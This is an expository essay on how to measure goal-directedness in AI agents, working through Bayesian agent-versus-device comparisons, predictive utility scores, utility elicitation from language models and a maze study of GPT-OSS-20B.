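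Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. The agent must see the whole state of its environment, maximise utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents based on language models.

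### Agents and devices

We may still be able to measure how useful it is to describe a system as having a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of description the *intentional stance*. For example, Levine points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator will ask what it was trying to do.

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a comparison between two kinds of explanation. We can explain a system as a *device*, by specifying directly which output follows each input, or as an *agent*, by specifying what it is trying to optimise and working out its outputs from that. We then use Bayes's rule to calculate which kind of explanation is more likely, given what the system did.

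Suppose we watch something set the gate on three evenings, when the river is at its lowest, second-highest and highest levels. Before watching, we think it is equally likely to be an agent or a device. An agent is equally likely to have the utilities of the farmer, the brick-dryer or the duck-keeper, can see the river, and picks at random among equally good settings. A device follows one of the 27 tables that assign a setting to each of the three levels. We give half of the device probability to the three tables that always use the same setting, and divide the other half equally among all 27.

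If the person opens the gate fully at the lowest level, opens it halfway at the second-highest and shuts it at the highest, only the farmer's utilities fit. This behaviour has a probability of 1/3 under the agent explanation and 1/54 under the device explanation. The probability that the person is an agent is therefore about 95%.

An agent with a simple goal in a simple environment can look just like a device following a fixed rule. If the person shuts the gate every evening, his behaviour fits the brick-dryer's utilities. But a brick-dryer would often have done something else, because at the lowest level a half-open gate also keeps the field dry, and at the highest level nothing does. The agent explanation gives this behaviour a probability of 1/18, while the device explanation gives it 5/27. The probability that the person is an agent is now only 23%, even if he really is the brick-dryer.

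These numbers depend on how we divided up the probability at the start, so the measure still relies on assumptions, though it makes them explicit. If we had given all 27 tables equal probability, the probability that the second person is an agent would have been 60%.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues define a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that function (quoted in Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*). The definition allows for agents that sometimes make mistakes.

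For the gate, we can start with a family of imperfect optimisers that choose better actions more often:

$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{2^{\beta\,EU(a)}}{\sum_b 2^{\beta\,EU(b)}}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the optimiser chooses at random. As $\beta$ increases, it becomes more and more likely to choose the best action. We find the value of $\beta$ that best predicts the real policy $\pi$, and then calculate how many bits better its predictions are than random guesses. With $n$ possible actions, the score is

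$$\max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log_2 \frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{1/n}.$$

The scores for four ways of setting the gate without seeing the river are:

| Behaviour | With the farmer's utilities | With the duck-keeper's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always half open | 1.58 | 0 |
| Half open 80% of the time, otherwise shut | 0.86 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Always fully open | 0 | 1.58 |

The highest possible score is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, because there are three settings. Changing the units of utility doesn't change the score, since $\beta$ changes to compensate. The neighbour who cares only whether the sunset is red always scores zero, because every setting is equally good for that purpose.

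The measure doesn't identify an agent's goal. Someone who always opens the gate halfway also scores 1.58 bits when measured by the utilities of the heron-watcher, who wants the field ankle-deep in water. To tell the two goals apart, we would have to change the river or the gate so that each goal favoured a different setting.

### What counts as wanting cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They imagine a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. Similarly, a stone that "wants" cheese but can't move looks the same as a stone that doesn't. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse wherever it goes, we can't distinguish a mouse that wants to reach the black hole from one that doesn't.

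MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for a utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in a grid without cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but I don't think this does much damage to the measure. A score of zero means that the behaviour gives us no evidence of the goal, which is what we should expect when there is no cheese. We can look for evidence by putting the mouse in a grid that has some.

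The objection about how precisely to state a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It is also unclear whether the mouse wants cheese if it would ignore a piece it couldn't eat until tomorrow. Further experiments can separate some of these goals, but we can always make the description more specific. For example, someone who wants to win a tennis match may behave the same way as someone who wants to win it by a certain margin.

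Optimal actions are also hard to compute in practice when several agents interact. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walked away might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell, and the watching mouse's best move depends on which is true. To work out what an optimal mouse would do, we have to model each mouse's model of the other, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

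Researchers who look inside a system still have to decide what counts as a goal. Xu and Rivera, whose method Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. They use examples from networks trained with frequent feedback and networks trained with rare feedback. They assume that rare feedback corresponds to goal-directedness, and the classifier can't be more reliable than this assumption.

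Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system. I agree, but a measure of fit can still be useful. Optimisation power also depends on a choice of default and a preference ordering, but once we have chosen these, there is a definite answer to whether the farmer or the duck-keeper steers the field more.

### Utility functions from stated choices

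In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to find utility functions for language models by asking the models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They fitted a utility to each outcome so that the outcome with the higher utility was usually the one the model had chosen. They reported that larger models chose more consistently.

Unlike Shah's recipe, a good fit of this kind isn't trivial. With 100 outcomes, 100 numbers have to account for the choices on 4,950 pairs. If utilities fitted to some of the pairs also predict the choices on the rest, the model's answers have a real pattern.

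However, the pattern is in the model's stated choices. The model might act differently when it has a task to do, much as a person's survey answers may not match their behaviour. How the question is asked can also affect the results. Suppose a model always picks the first option listed. If we ask about every pair in both orders and average the results, the model will seem indifferent between all outcomes, although it has no attitude to them.

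Forced choices also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. A model that chooses the egg over the album half the time might be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Thornley's test would be to add a dollar to the egg and see whether the model then reliably chose it.

### Ability and willingness

An AI system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't using the ability it has. In another 2025 paper, Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the method estimates a system's abilities in controlled environments, then calculates how well a system with those abilities could do if it used them fully.

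Suppose a language model reads a river gauge correctly 90% of the time when that is its only task, and chooses the right gate setting 90% of the time when we tell it the river level. If the errors are independent and any error means failure, it should succeed about 81% of the time when it has to do both. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, it isn't making full use of its abilities. A weaker model that does each part correctly 75% of the time should succeed at both about 56% of the time. If it does, it is making almost full use of its abilities, even though it succeeds less often than the first model.

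Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Arghal and colleagues, the results showed that goal-directedness is measurably different from performance and generalises across tasks. This evidence is useful because Everitt and colleagues don't treat every failure as a lack of goal-directedness. But the goal still comes from the experimenter's instructions, so the tests measure how fully a model pursues a task it was given, not whether it has a goal of its own.

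### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied one language model, OpenAI's fairly small GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a text picture of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They always let the model see the whole grid because even leading models did badly when they could see only part of one. Those models often revisited squares for no reason, which made it hard to tell whether they lacked ability or goal-directedness.

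The researchers used grids of five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with six densities of walls. They made ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for 3,000 runs in total. They compared each move with the moves that lie on a shortest path. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls.

Reflecting or rotating the grid, swapping its rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference to the results. We would expect this if the model is responding to the task and not to accidental features of the picture. A rule such as "usually go right" would fail on a reflected grid.

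They also tested whether the model could handle an instrumental goal. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to collect a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless:

| | Key and door | Key without a door |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% |
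| Picked up the key | 100% | 17% |

In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, the grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of the runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of the runs with the key and 75.5% of those without it, but with about 100 runs of each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

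An expected-utility maximiser whose utility depended only on reaching the goal would have no reason to go out of its way for a useless key. We could give the model a utility function that also values keys, but it ignored the key in 83% of the runs without a door, so that value would have to be small or vary from run to run. It seems more likely to me that the model has learned that keys are usually worth collecting and sometimes acts on this even when the key is useless.

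Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, which are programs that read information about the grid from the model's internal activity. They used these to find a rough map, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. Its internal activity contained more about the layout and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

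Probing a model's internal representations helps separate its goals from its mistakes. If a probe shows that the model represents the goal square in the wrong place, a move in the wrong direction may be sensible given that false belief. But finding the square's location with a probe doesn't show that the model values reaching it, because a model that avoided the square would also need to represent where it was.
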